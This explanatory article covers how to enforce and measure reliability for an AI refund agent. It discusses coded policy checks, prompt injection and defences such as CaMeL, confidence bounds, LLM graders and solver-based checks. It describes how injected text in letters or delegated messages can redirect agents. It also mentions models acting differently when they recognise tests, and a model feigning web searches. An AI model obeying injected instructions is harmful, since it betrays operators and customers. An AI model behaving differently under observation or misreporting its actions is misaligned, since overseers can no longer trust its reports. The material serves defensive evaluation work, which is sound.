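The researchers then examined the requirements for the airline agent, a voice assistant in a car, and an assistant for medical records. After setting aside sentences that required nothing of the agent, they had 126 requirements and judged that code could enforce 93 of them, the 74% mentioned earlier. The share was 42 of 51 for the airline, 17 of 18 for the car and 34 of 57 for the medical assistant. The medical benchmark had no safety policy, so language models drafted one for the study. Without the medical assistant, the enforceable share would be 86%. Three agents are too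 few to establish a general figure, but they show that rules can cover a large part of a realistic policy.

Most of the enforceable requirements, 88 of 93 (95%), also need only simple checks. The most common check validates a tool call against the database, for example by confirming that no part of a flight has taken place before cancelling it. Other requirements need a fixed output format, a confirmation step that code controls, or a prewritten message. The remaining five, all in the medical policy, require rules about the order of actions or tracking where information goes.

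Finally, they ran the agents with and without the coded checks. The policy was in the prompt in both cases.

| Agent and model | Runs that broke an enforceable requirement, without checks | Tasks completed, without checks | Tasks completed, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
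| Medical records with manipulative users, GPT-5 | 62% | not measured | not measured |

With the checks, no runs in any row broke a requirement, by design, but this applies only to the requirements that the researchers had coded. For the medical agent, they had coded 23 of the 34 enforceable requirements. Ten of the other 11 needed medical knowledge that they lacked, such as the right dosage units for each drug.

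The agents completed more tasks with the checks than without them, although engineers often object that rules make an agent less useful. Hong and colleagues suggest, based on the transcripts, that this happened because a blocked call returns an error message naming the broken requirement, and the agent then tries a permitted way. The improvement was statistically clear for the car and medical agents, but not for the airline agent, which had only 50 tasks. But the medical agent completed 64% of tasks in the benchmark's original design, where it composes its own web requests, so the rise from there to 67% could be chance. The evidence that simple checks do no serious harm is stronger than the evidence that they help.

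Fixed rules could not enforce four kinds of requirement. Code cannot decide whether the agent keeps a neutral tone or invents information, although a logic solver can check some answers once a model has translated them into logic. A simple check also could not make the agent follow a procedure in conversation, such as asking for the customer's details before the trip details. The fourth kind requires common sense. For example, the airline policy forbids offering compensation unless the customer "explicitly asks for it", and customers can ask in too many ways for a rule to list.

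An engineer can sometimes replace such a requirement with a cruder one that code can guarantee. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". This makes customers type what is in effect a password, and an airline might reasonably prefer a learned judgement with a known failure rate.

### Why SQL injection has a fix and prompt injection does not

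Vendors also sell protection against prompt injection, in which a language model treats text from an outsider, such as a line in an email, as an instruction. Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older problem with databases, but it has no similar fix. David C explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

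SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. If a program pastes a customer's text into an SQL command, the database can run part of that text as a command. With a parameterised query, the program instead sends a command that contains a blank, and sends the customer's text separately as the value for the blank. The way the database is built guarantees that it treats the text as data, whatever the text contains.

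A language model has no such separation. The operator's instructions and the customer's email reach it as one sequence of tokens, and it predicts the next token from all of them. Developers can mark the email as data, train the model to give the operator's instructions priority, or use a detector to flag suspicious text. These measures can lower the failure rate, but they all depend on learned behaviour or on anticipating what an outsider will write. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix and warns buyers about products that claim to "stop" it.

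The article recommends deterministic safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. One such safeguard, from an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is to give a model processing someone's text only that person's privileges. While reading a customer's letter, the refund assistant could then do only what that customer could do on the airline's website.

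### CaMeL: separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, applies the idea of the parameterised query to AI agents. A language model writes a program before the system reads any outside text, and ordinary software then runs the program. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) calls this approach "code-then-execute".

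Suppose an airline employee asks a CaMeL agent to read a customer's letter and email the customer the status of her refund. A "privileged" model receives the employee's request and a description of the available tools, but not the letter. It writes a program that fetches the letter, extracts the ticket number, looks up the refund and sends an email. When the program runs, a second, "quarantined" model reads the letter and extracts the number. This model cannot use tools, and the privileged model never receives its output. The software also tracks where each value came from and checks a security policy before every tool call. A policy might allow refund details to go only to the address on file for that ticket.

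Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, define the resulting guarantee as control-flow integrity, which means that trusted information alone determines the plan. Outside text can influence which of the plan's existing branches the program takes, but it cannot add a new one. If the program contains no payment, no letter can cause one, even if it completely misleads the quarantined model. The guarantee does not cover the content of the result. A misleading letter can still produce the wrong ticket number, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that outside text can alter the wording of an email that the plan sends.

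CaMeL's guarantee depends on several assumptions. One is that the user's request can be trusted, which is reasonable when the user is an employee. In the airline's public chat the user is a customer, so CaMeL would protect customers from other people's text, but the airline would still be exposed to malicious requests from customers. The privileged model is a learned model and may write the wrong program. The policies and the software that enforces them also have to be correct.

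CaMeL's guarantee also depends on there being only one agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that it can fail when one CaMeL agent delegates work to another, because the second agent treats the whole message, including any outside text, as a trusted request. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and outside data through separate channels.

CaMeL can also leave many tasks undone. Zhou and colleagues ran it with four models from 2026 on 21 workplace-messaging tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that handle untrusted text. CaMeL completed four to six tasks with its security policies on, depending on the model, and 13 to 17 with them off, so most of the loss came from the policies rather than the split between two models. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar result on 97 ordinary tasks. CaMeL completed 29, while SecureClaw and another rule-based defence, Progent, completed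 59 each. But CaMeL blocked all 629 attempted injections, while SecureClaw let through 4 and Progent 24.

Both papers present a rival to CaMeL, and CaMeL's developers might have configured CaMeL better than the papers did. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested multi-CaMeL without security policies and found that it reduced task completion only modestly for the strongest models. Better models may therefore lose fewer tasks to the split, but they cannot make a strict policy permit more.

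Ordinary tests may not show how much protection policies add. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, all four models resisted all 105 AgentDojo injections even with policies off. The researchers then ran a harsher test on their own system, ELBA, in which the agent writes programs that must pass a strict automatic check before they run. They forced the part that reads outside text to obey any instructions it found there. Without policies, up to 42% of the injected instructions succeeded. With policies, none succeeded in 2,940 trials, though the agents also completed far fewer of their proper tasks. The airline's engineers can test any supposed fixed rule in a similar way. For example, they can replace the language model with handwritten refund orders, including absurd ones, and check whether any order above $50 goes through without approval.

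Other designs try to recover some of the lost usefulness. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) argues that planning everything in advance works badly for long tasks, such as repairing software, because the agent has to see the result of one step before it chooses the next. In this design, a model that reads outside text passes short hints to a model that acts. Code enforces the length limit, but this fixed rule guarantees only that the hints are short. The argument for safety also relies on an assumption about learned behaviour, that a short text will seldom redirect a strong model.

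In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rely on code for the guarantee. Their agent writes programs in a restricted form of Scala, and the compiler rejects any program that could send classified data to a forbidden place. They report no significant loss in task performance. The guarantee covers all inputs, provided that the compiler and the access-control library are correct. However, a measurement study, *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), found that rules on where data may go impose a burden that a better arrangement of agents can reduce only up to a point.

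These losses look very different from the results at Carnegie Mellon, where simple checks caused no measurable loss. The difference probably comes from the kind of rule. A check on a refund amount blocks only the orders it is meant to block, while a rule about where data came from also blocks many harmless actions, because most useful work for a customer involves something the customer wrote. The airline should therefore start with simple checks on tool calls and add data-flow rules where a leak would be bad enough to justify the lost tasks.

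### Rules that a language model drafts

Writing rules by hand is slow, and several groups now have language models draft them. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) had a language model translate the 88-rule medical policy from the Carnegie Mellon study into Cedar, an open-source language for access rules from Amazon Web Services. A program rejected drafts with errors or contradictions, and another language model judged whether each draft kept the meaning of the original. Cedar's engine then enforces the finished rules without any language model. If the engine fails, the system blocks the action.

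Enforcement is therefore fixed, but until a person reads the Cedar rules, only a learned model has judged whether they match the English policy. Mondl and colleagues applied their rules to recorded runs in which the agent had already passed the hand-coded checks. Cedar blocked 167 of 300 ordinary runs, including 85 of the 86 that tried to write to a medical record. They interpret this as evidence that their rules cover more of the policy than the hand-coded checks do, which may be right, since the policy requires a confirmation before every write. But an incorrect translation of the policy could also block nearly every write, and the block rate cannot distinguish the two explanations. The researchers did not measure how many tasks an agent could complete under these rules, so a person should read the rules to check that they match the policy.

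VEPA lets the rules change while the system is in use. After each round of feedback, a language model proposes edits. A program accepts them only if no two rules could give opposite verdicts on the same record, and a new rule takes effect only once enough labelled cases support it. On three benchmarks, the active rules eventually covered between 80% and 89% of cases. On those cases, their F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, reached 0.81 on one benchmark and 0.76 on another. That was better than the learned guardrails in the comparison, but the rules still gave many wrong verdicts, even though they were consistent and repeatable. Nguyen and colleagues also tested a language model as a fallback for cases without a rule, and they exclude its decisions from the guarantee. A buyer of such a system should ask what share of decisions the rules make and which version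 of the rules the guarantee covers.

Cedar evaluates each request separately and keeps no record of earlier ones, so it cannot detect a refund split into two $40 orders unless the airline gives it the total already refunded on that ticket. That figure should come from the payment ledger, not from the language model's account of the conversation.

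## Measuring a failure rate by testing

The airline can promise only a failure rate for the refund assistant's answers, and it has to measure that rate. It can randomly sample the answers that the learned checker releases, have employees compare each one with the refund policy, and count the wrong ones. It then has to base its promise on an upper confidence bound, a figure that the true rate would exceed in only a small, stated fraction of repeated tests.

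### A test without failures

Suppose the true failure rate is p and the airline tests n independently drawn answers. Each answer is right with probability 1 − p, so all n are right with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean result would have a probability of just 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. After 3,000 answers without a failure, the airline can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, fewer than 5% of such tests would finish without a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces bounds of this kind to papers from 1934 and 1983.

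The same formula gives the number of test cases needed to support a claimed failure rate. The healthcare company Pieces Technologies advertised a severe hallucination rate of "fewer than 1 per 100,000". Supporting that claim requires 3 ÷ 0.00001, or 300,000, independent cases without a failure.

Many good products would fail such a test. A product with a true failure rate of 1 in 200,000, half the rate the vendor promises, would get through 300,000 cases without a failure only 22% of the time. To have an 80% chance of passing, it would need a true rate of about 1 in 1.3 million. A vendor can plan a larger test that tolerates some failures, using about 474,000 cases to allow one failure or 630,000 to allow two, but it must choose the size before seeing the results.

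The usual formula for error bars, the square root of r(1 − r)/n, where r is the observed failure rate and n is the number of cases, is no help when a test finds no failures, because it gives an error bar of zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, advise against using it for tests with fewer than a few hundred cases. In their simulations with 100 questions, its "95%" intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws cases from the sample, has the same defect. If the sample contains no failures, every redraw also contains none, so the interval collapses to [0, 0], as *Scoring What Matters* (2026) notes.

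Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian interval over the "exact" Clopper-Pearson interval, which tends to be too wide. The figures here still use Clopper-Pearson because, for a promise to customers, a bound that is slightly too high seems better than one that is too low.

### Six wrong answers in 3,000

Suppose employees check 3,000 randomly drawn released answers and find 6 wrong, an observed rate of 0.2%. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a sample of this size would have a 5% chance of containing 6 or fewer wrong answers. Calculated with statistical software, it is 0.39%. If the assistant releases 10,000 answers a day, the best estimate is 20 wrong answers a day, and the airline can be 95% confident that the long-run average is no more than about 39.

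| Wrong answers among 3,000 | Observed rate | One-sided 95% upper bound | Wrong answers a day at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10% | 10 |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% | 16 |
| 6 | 0.20% | 0.39% | 39 |
| 30 | 1.00% | 1.35% | 135 |

If the airline checked ten times as many cases and the same share failed, 60 in 30,000, the bound would fall from 0.39% to 0.25%. The airline would have to pay for 27,000 more checks to lower the maximum it can promise from 39 failures a day to 25.

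The daily number of failures also depends on how failure is defined. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies measured rates by the volume of requests under three definitions, which range from counting only harmful replies to also counting gibberish. One model produced gibberish in 6.1% of its replies, so at 10,000 requests a day, counting gibberish could add about 610 failures.

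### When the cases come from another population

The bound holds only for the population from which the airline drew its sample. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of test questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second figure needs wider error bars, because another set of questions could have been easier or harder. Even the wider error bars are valid only if the test questions resemble that population, and questions that engineers make up often differ from what customers ask.

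Real traffic is a better source of test conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, removed the last reply, and had a new model write a replacement. They used the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after release. Across 60 comparisons, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates.

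Their largest error for GPT-5.4 was much worse. They forecast that "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched, would occur in 1.7 per 100,000 conversations. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the test software and the live product, rather than to changes in what users asked. Without those differences, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's, though they were more accurate for most of the rates that changed substantially.

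A confidence bound does not account for such errors. A 21-fold error would turn a bound of 1 in 100,000 into about 1 in 5,000. The airline can replay last month's requests through a new assistant before release, but it should also sample live answers afterwards and recalculate the bound.

Replayed conversations also don't look like tests, which helps because models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from tests or real use, it classified at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations.

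The airline can correct for a difference between its test sample and its real traffic only if it can quantify that difference. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) weights each failure by how common such a case is in real use relative to the test. If Portuguese messages make up 2% of requests and 20% of the test, a failure on one of them counts as a tenth of a failure.

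### Repeated and clustered cases

A vendor might reach 300,000 cases by taking 3,000 old tickets and rewording each one a hundred times. If the assistant misreads the fare conditions in a ticket, it will probably do so in all hundred versions. In the extreme case, where all versions of a ticket pass or fail together, the vendor has only 3,000 independent cases, and a test with no failures supports an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate instead of 0.001%.

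Failures tend to cluster. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) varied the names and numbers in school mathematics problems to produce about 100,000 versions of each. For one small OpenAI model, 82% of the failures on a juggling problem occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. The model correctly calculated that there were 84 golf balls, but then gave 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. For two other combinations of model and problem, a single value accounted for 81% and 86% of the failures. In each case, a test that left out the value would have made the model look far more reliable than it was.

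Statisticians can widen the error bars to allow for clusters, but Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual adjustment still gave intervals that were too narrow when the test was small. The adjustment also doesn't work when the test finds no failures, because it adds a correction of zero to error bars of zero width. The simplest remedy is to draw one case per ticket and, if possible, one per customer.

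### Tuning on the test and stopping early

The airline's engineers will rewrite the prompt to fix the 6 wrong answers. If they then run the same 3,000 cases and find no failures, they can't claim a rate below 0.1%, because they chose the new prompt to pass those cases. They need a fresh sample to support that claim. Developers can also tune on a test unintentionally, when its questions end up in a model's training data. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a July 2026 programme in which NIST tests models on data that their developers cannot access.

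Fresh samples don't help if the engineers report only the best of many results. Suppose they try 20 prompts, each with a true failure rate of 0.2%, on separate samples of 3,000 cases. The chance that at least one prompt fails no more than once is about 30%. The bound for that prompt would be at most 0.16%, which is below the true rate. The engineers would therefore make a false claim about 30% of the time with a method that should do so at most 5% of the time. They should use one set of cases to choose the prompt and another to measure it.

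Testers can make the same mistake with a single prompt by checking the bound as results come in and stopping when it looks good. Li and colleagues solve this with an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the failure rate is below some value u. After each case, the gambler's money is multiplied by

1 + λ(u − X)

where X is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the bet. If the true rate is above u, the bets lose money on average, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The word "ever" is what makes the method useful. Testers can look after every case, stop as soon as the gambler has $20, and still be 95% confident that the rate is below u. With λ = 1 and no failures, this takes about 3/u cases, the same as before. But a single failure would then wipe out almost all the money, so the method of Li and colleagues spreads the money over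 bets of different sizes and starting times.

The method can also be applied to the chance that the next case shows a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. This measure suits developers who fix each kind of failure as they find it. On records of real work by coding agents, testers needed 3,045 sessions on average to show that this chance was below 10%.

### Users who search for failures

Even a perfect measurement of the average failure rate does not guarantee anything about how often a user who is looking for failures will find them. At a failure rate of 0.2%, someone who sends 1,000 random ordinary requests has an 86% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. Someone who learns from each attempt needs far fewer requests to find a failure. The clusters that Kim and colleagues found would help such a person, who could discover the equivalent of "2/7" in the refund policy and use it in every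 claim.

The airline can hire people to attack the assistant, and it should fix any flaws they find. If they find nothing in a week, that is evidence about those people and that week. It does not give a failure rate against future attackers, because nobody can draw a random sample of the methods they will invent. A promise that has to hold against future attackers needs a fixed rule or a proof for every input in a stated set.

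### When a model grades the answers

If an employee needs two minutes to check an answer, 300,000 answers take 10,000 hours, or between five and six years of one person's work. Many developers therefore have another language model do the grading. Its errors then enter the measured rate:

observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of right answers that it passes. If a grader has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, then 300,000 answers will include about 3 wrong ones, and the grader will flag about 3,000 right ones. The observed failure rate would be 1.0009%, compared with 1% for a perfect assistant. Chance typically moves the number of false alarms by about 50, so we can't tell from the total number of flags whether the 3 failures exist.

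If the airline knows the grader's two error rates, it can solve the equation for p. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which dates from 1978:

p = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For an observed rate of 1.2%, the grader above gives p = 0.22%. But if its specificity is 98.9%, p is 0.11%, and if it is 99.1%, p is 0.34%. The airline has to estimate specificity from cases that people have labelled, and it would need a great many labels to estimate it to within a tenth of a percentage point. Lee and colleagues therefore include this uncertainty in their confidence intervals. In their tests on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two replies, none of seven grading models did well enough to beat using the human labels alone, though one did on an easier benchmark.

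A grader's error rates can also change with the model it grades. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) summarises a grader's quality as sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, the same grader scored 0.38 on answers from one model and 0.09 on answers from another. Applying one model's correction to both could make the worse model appear better with high confidence. An airline that replaces its assistant should therefore measure the grader's error rates again.

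Graders may do better at checking a refund against a written policy than at judging which reply people prefer. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences only 68% of the time, but people often disagree with each other about preferences too.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns the correction into a pass/fail test. The test takes the share of answers the grader would flag if the failure rate were exactly at the promised limit, then subtracts a margin for uncertainty. A model passes if the grader flags a smaller share than this threshold. One demonstration used a limit of 25%, with 100 human labels and 10,000 grader labels.

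When the limit to be certified is much lower, the grader can flag few answers beyond those it would flag by mistake. Suppose the airline wants to certify a failure rate below 0.4% using the 99%-specific grader, 100,000 graded answers and 3,000 human labels. By the formula of Feng and colleagues, the grader could flag no more than about 1.04% of answers, and it would flag 1% even if the assistant never failed.

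### Correcting the grader with a human-labelled sample

Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating the two error rates separately. The airline has the grader assess a large set of answers, and has people label a small random sample from the same population. The sample shows by how much the grader overstates or understates the failure rate. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) give the formula, which for failure rates is:

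estimate = share flagged in the large set − (share flagged in the sample − share truly wrong in the sample)

Suppose the grader flags 1.15% of 100,000 answers as wrong. In a separate sample of 3,000, it flags 1.2% and employees find 0.2% wrong, so it overstates the error rate by 1 percentage point. The estimated error rate for the 100,000 answers is then 1.15% − 1% = 0.15%. The method is right on average over repeated samples, however bad the grader is.

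For rare failures, however, it can be less precise than ignoring the grader. With a true failure rate of 0.2% and the same grader, the variance formula of Chen and colleagues gives a standard error of 0.19 percentage points, compared with 0.08 for the 3,000 human labels alone. The error is larger because false alarms are about five times as common as real failures, and their number in the small sample varies by chance.

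A refinement called PPI++ gives the grader less weight when it is less informative:

estimate = share truly wrong in the sample + λ × (share flagged in the large set − share flagged in the sample)

The best weight λ in this example is about 0.15, which changes the estimate to 0.19%. The grader then helps about as much as 15% more human labels would. Chen and colleagues show that for yes/no verdicts, no method can be more precise than this in large samples of this kind.

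Graders save much more work when failures are common. Li and colleagues added a similar correction to their method and needed 896 human labels instead of 3,045 to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%, but they had to run 8,943 sessions.

The airline could also have employees read every answer that the grader flags, which would remove the false alarms. The grader could still pass wrong answers, so employees would need to sample the passed answers too. The zero-failure bound applies again here. If they read 3,000 passed answers and find nothing wrong, up to 0.1% of the passed answers could still be wrong.

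### Failure rates too low to test

Aviation engineers recognized the limits of testing long before language models existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers flight software that may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. Such software would run for about 10 billion hours on average before its first failure. Testing for that long would take 1.14 million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

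They also examined whether engineers could fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one program, the failure rate per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six recorded stages of fixing. If that trend continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) and argued that combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not enough.

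Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive few inputs and that engineers can test much faster than real time. The refund assistant partly qualifies, since the airline can run thousands of copies at once. But the airline lacks enough real cases and people to label them. To promise one wrong answer in a billion, it would need 3 billion cases, more than 800 years of its requests.

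Testing more where failures are likely can reduce the number of runs needed. Kim and colleagues calculate that estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about 10% takes 10 million ordinary runs. Their method searches for failures, draws more cases that resemble them, and gives each failure a lower weight to correct for the oversampling. For one model and problem, this needed 156 times fewer runs. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, similarly shift effort towards half-written answers that seem likely to end in failure.

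The method of Kim and colleagues has to find some failures before it can learn where to look, and they left out models that failed too rarely. It is therefore better at measuring a known weakness with few tests than at showing that a model has none. It also requires knowing how often each kind of case occurs in real use, which is easy for a mathematics template but hard for customers' letters.

Another way is to use evidence from before the test. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues developed an approach now known as conservative Bayesian inference. An expert states only a limited belief about the failure rate, and the calculation uses the most pessimistic assumption about everything else.

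For example, suppose the airline is 90% sure before testing that the failure rate is at most 1 in a million, and wants to be 95% sure that it is below 1 in 100,000. The most pessimistic assumption is that the rate is exactly 1 in a million with a probability of 90%, and otherwise just above 1 in 100,000, where a test is least likely to expose it. Each case without a failure then slightly favours the first possibility. After n such cases, the odds that the promise is true are

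(0.9 ÷ 0.1) × e^(0.000009 × n)

The airline needs odds of 19 to 1, which takes about 83,000 cases instead of 300,000. If it was only 50% sure at the start, it would need about 327,000, so the prior belief would save nothing. (The 95% here is a degree of belief, not a success rate over repeated tests.)

The saving depends on whether the 90% is justified. Engineers can justify such confidence in a fixed rule by reading its code, but nobody can read the numbers in a language model that way, and the model's record on other tasks is weak evidence about errors as rare as one in a million. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, warn that when the tests may not be independent, a long run of successes can eventually make the conservative assessor less confident if the assessor did not start with enough confidence. This is because strongly correlated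 tests could also produce such a run.

Testing must also start again after every change to the software. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts that strong prior confidence can reduce the testing needed to a feasible amount, but requires that all of it use the same version of the software. At 10,000 requests a day, the airline needs a month to collect 300,000 live cases. If it updates its language model every three weeks, it will never complete the test.

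## When a logic solver depends on a language model's translation

Automated Reasoning checks, a product from Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), compares a language model's answers with a company's written policy. It seems to make such long tests unnecessary. AWS's product announcement, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026), offers "mathematical guarantees rather than probabilistic testing" and "up to 99% accuracy" in the same sentence.

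In August 2025, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) introduced the phrases "up to 99%" and "provable assurance", which are hard to reconcile because a proof has no error rate. The first announcement, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024), gave no percentage. It said that the tools "are not guessing or predicting accuracy" and supply a proof that a response is accurate. The missing 1% comes from the steps in which language models translate English into logic.

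### From a price list to a verdict

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (by An, Bayless and colleagues, most of whom work at AWS) describes the system and explains it using a park's admission policy.

Admission to the park costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get a 40% discount, but any discount adds a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half of the admission with credits, which are worth $1 each and cost $3 for five. Anyone who uses credits gets a discount of at most 25%. "A federal tax of 10% applies to the final expense". A senior with $35.40 asks a chatbot whether that is enough to visit in the low season, and it answers that it is not.

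The system checks this answer in four steps.

1. A language model turns the policy into variables and rules in a formal language. The low-season rule becomes (=> isLowSeason (= admissionFee (* 0.75 baseFee))), which means "if it is the low season, the admission fee is 0.75 times the base fee". This happens once per policy, and people can review and correct the result.

2. Three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion. Here the premises are that the visitor is a senior, that it is the low season and that she has $35.40. The conclusion is that she cannot enter.

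3. A logic solver compares the translations. A solver is a program that works out whether a set of logical and arithmetical statements can all be true together. The confidence score is the share of the translations that support the same claim. By default all three must agree, and otherwise the system reports that the text is ambiguous.

4. The solver looks for a case in which the rules and premises are true and the conclusion is false. If no such case exists, the conclusion follows and the verdict is "Valid".

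For the park, the solver finds such a case. Without credits, the visitor pays $22.50 after the discount and $32.50 with the processing fee. Tax brings this to $35.75, which is 35 cents over her budget. If she buys 15 credits for $9, her discount falls to 25% and the admission rises to $38.125. But the credits cover $15 of that, so she spends $9 on credits and $23.125 in cash. With tax, the total is $35.34, which is within her budget. Buying 5 or 10 credits would leave her over budget, and 20 would exceed half of the admission. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, had judged the chatbot's answer correct. Both dismissed the credits because of the smaller discount, without calculating the price.

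The verdict is therefore "Satisfiable", meaning the answer could be true or false depending on something it leaves out. The system returns an example of each case. If the conclusion contradicts the rules, the verdict is "Invalid". If the premises themselves contradict the rules, it is "Impossible". The system tests for this first, because in classical logic every conclusion follows from a contradiction.

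The solver did better than the language models here, but its answer depends on how step 1 translated the tax rule. An and colleagues apply the tax to what the visitor spends, $32.125. If the park meant a tax on the admission fee of $38.125, the visitor would need $35.94, no purchase of credits would get her in, and the chatbot's "no" would be right. The solver would calculate correctly under either reading, but it cannot determine which one the park intended.

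### Which steps are proved

| Step | What performs it | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Policy into rules | A language model, with optional human review | Nothing by itself, and an error here can affect every later verdict |
| Answer into premises and conclusion | Three language models | Nothing by itself, though testers can measure a failure rate |
| Comparison of the translations | Solver | The translations agree in meaning, whether or not they are right |
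| Does the conclusion follow? | Solver | It follows from these rules and these premises |
| Releasing or stopping the answer | The customer's own code | Every input, if no answer can go round it |

As the last row shows, the product reports its findings but does not block anything, according to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, so an airline that switches it on and ignores the findings gets no protection from it.

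AWS's technical documentation separates learned from proved steps much as the table does. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* warns that translation uses language models and "may contain errors", and describes the solver's step as sound if the translation is correct. AWS's *AutomatedReasoningCheckValidFinding*, where programmers can look up the "Valid" verdict, uses stronger language, describing the claims as "definitively true" with "no possible alternative interpretations". That description is accurate for the formulas, but it applies to the English sentences only if the models translated them correctly.

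A "Valid" verdict also covers only what the policy's variables can express. AWS gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". The system may approve this sentence if no variable records whether a note is fake. It will probably list the fake note as untranslated, and AWS advises customers to treat untranslated content as a warning.

The premises can also be false. If a customer writes that the airline denied her boarding, the solver treats her claim as true, so the airline again needs to get the fact from its gate records.

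*Certified Correctness in Neural Constraint Reasoning Requires Symbolic Integration* (Kong, Zhang and Liu, 2026) describes the same split in a program that solves Sudoku puzzles from pictures. A neural network reads the digits and a solver fills in the grid. The finished grid always obeys the rules of Sudoku, but if the network misreads a 7 as a 1, the solver solves a different puzzle.

### What the 99% is a percentage of

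To measure the whole pipeline, An and colleagues started with 391 questions and answers about 59 policy documents. They made faulty versions of many answers by removing a condition, reversing the claim or merging contradictory conditions. This gave 563 cases, of which 377 should be approved and 186 should not. They ran each case three times, because a language model's output can vary between runs, for a total of 1,689 decisions.

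| | Approved | Not approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer deserved approval | 169 | 962 | 1,131 |
| Answer did not | 10 | 548 | 558 |

The system made 10 wrong approvals. Whether that looks like an excellent result or a mediocre one depends on the denominator.

| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Soundness", as An and colleagues define it | 1 − 10/1,689 | 99.4% |
| Bad answers that got approval | 10/558 | 1.8% |
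| Approvals that were wrong | 10/179 | 5.6% |
| Recall, the share of good answers approved | 169/1,131 | 14.9% |
| Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right | 717/1,689 | 42% |

AWS's announcements don't define "accuracy". Accuracy in the usual sense was 42% in this test, and "detecting correct responses" sounds most like recall, which was 14.9%. The only figure in the table near 99% is what An and colleagues call soundness. They borrow the word from logic, where a checker is sound if everything it approves has the property being checked, given the checker's assumptions. This pipeline made ten wrong approvals, so it is not sound in that sense.

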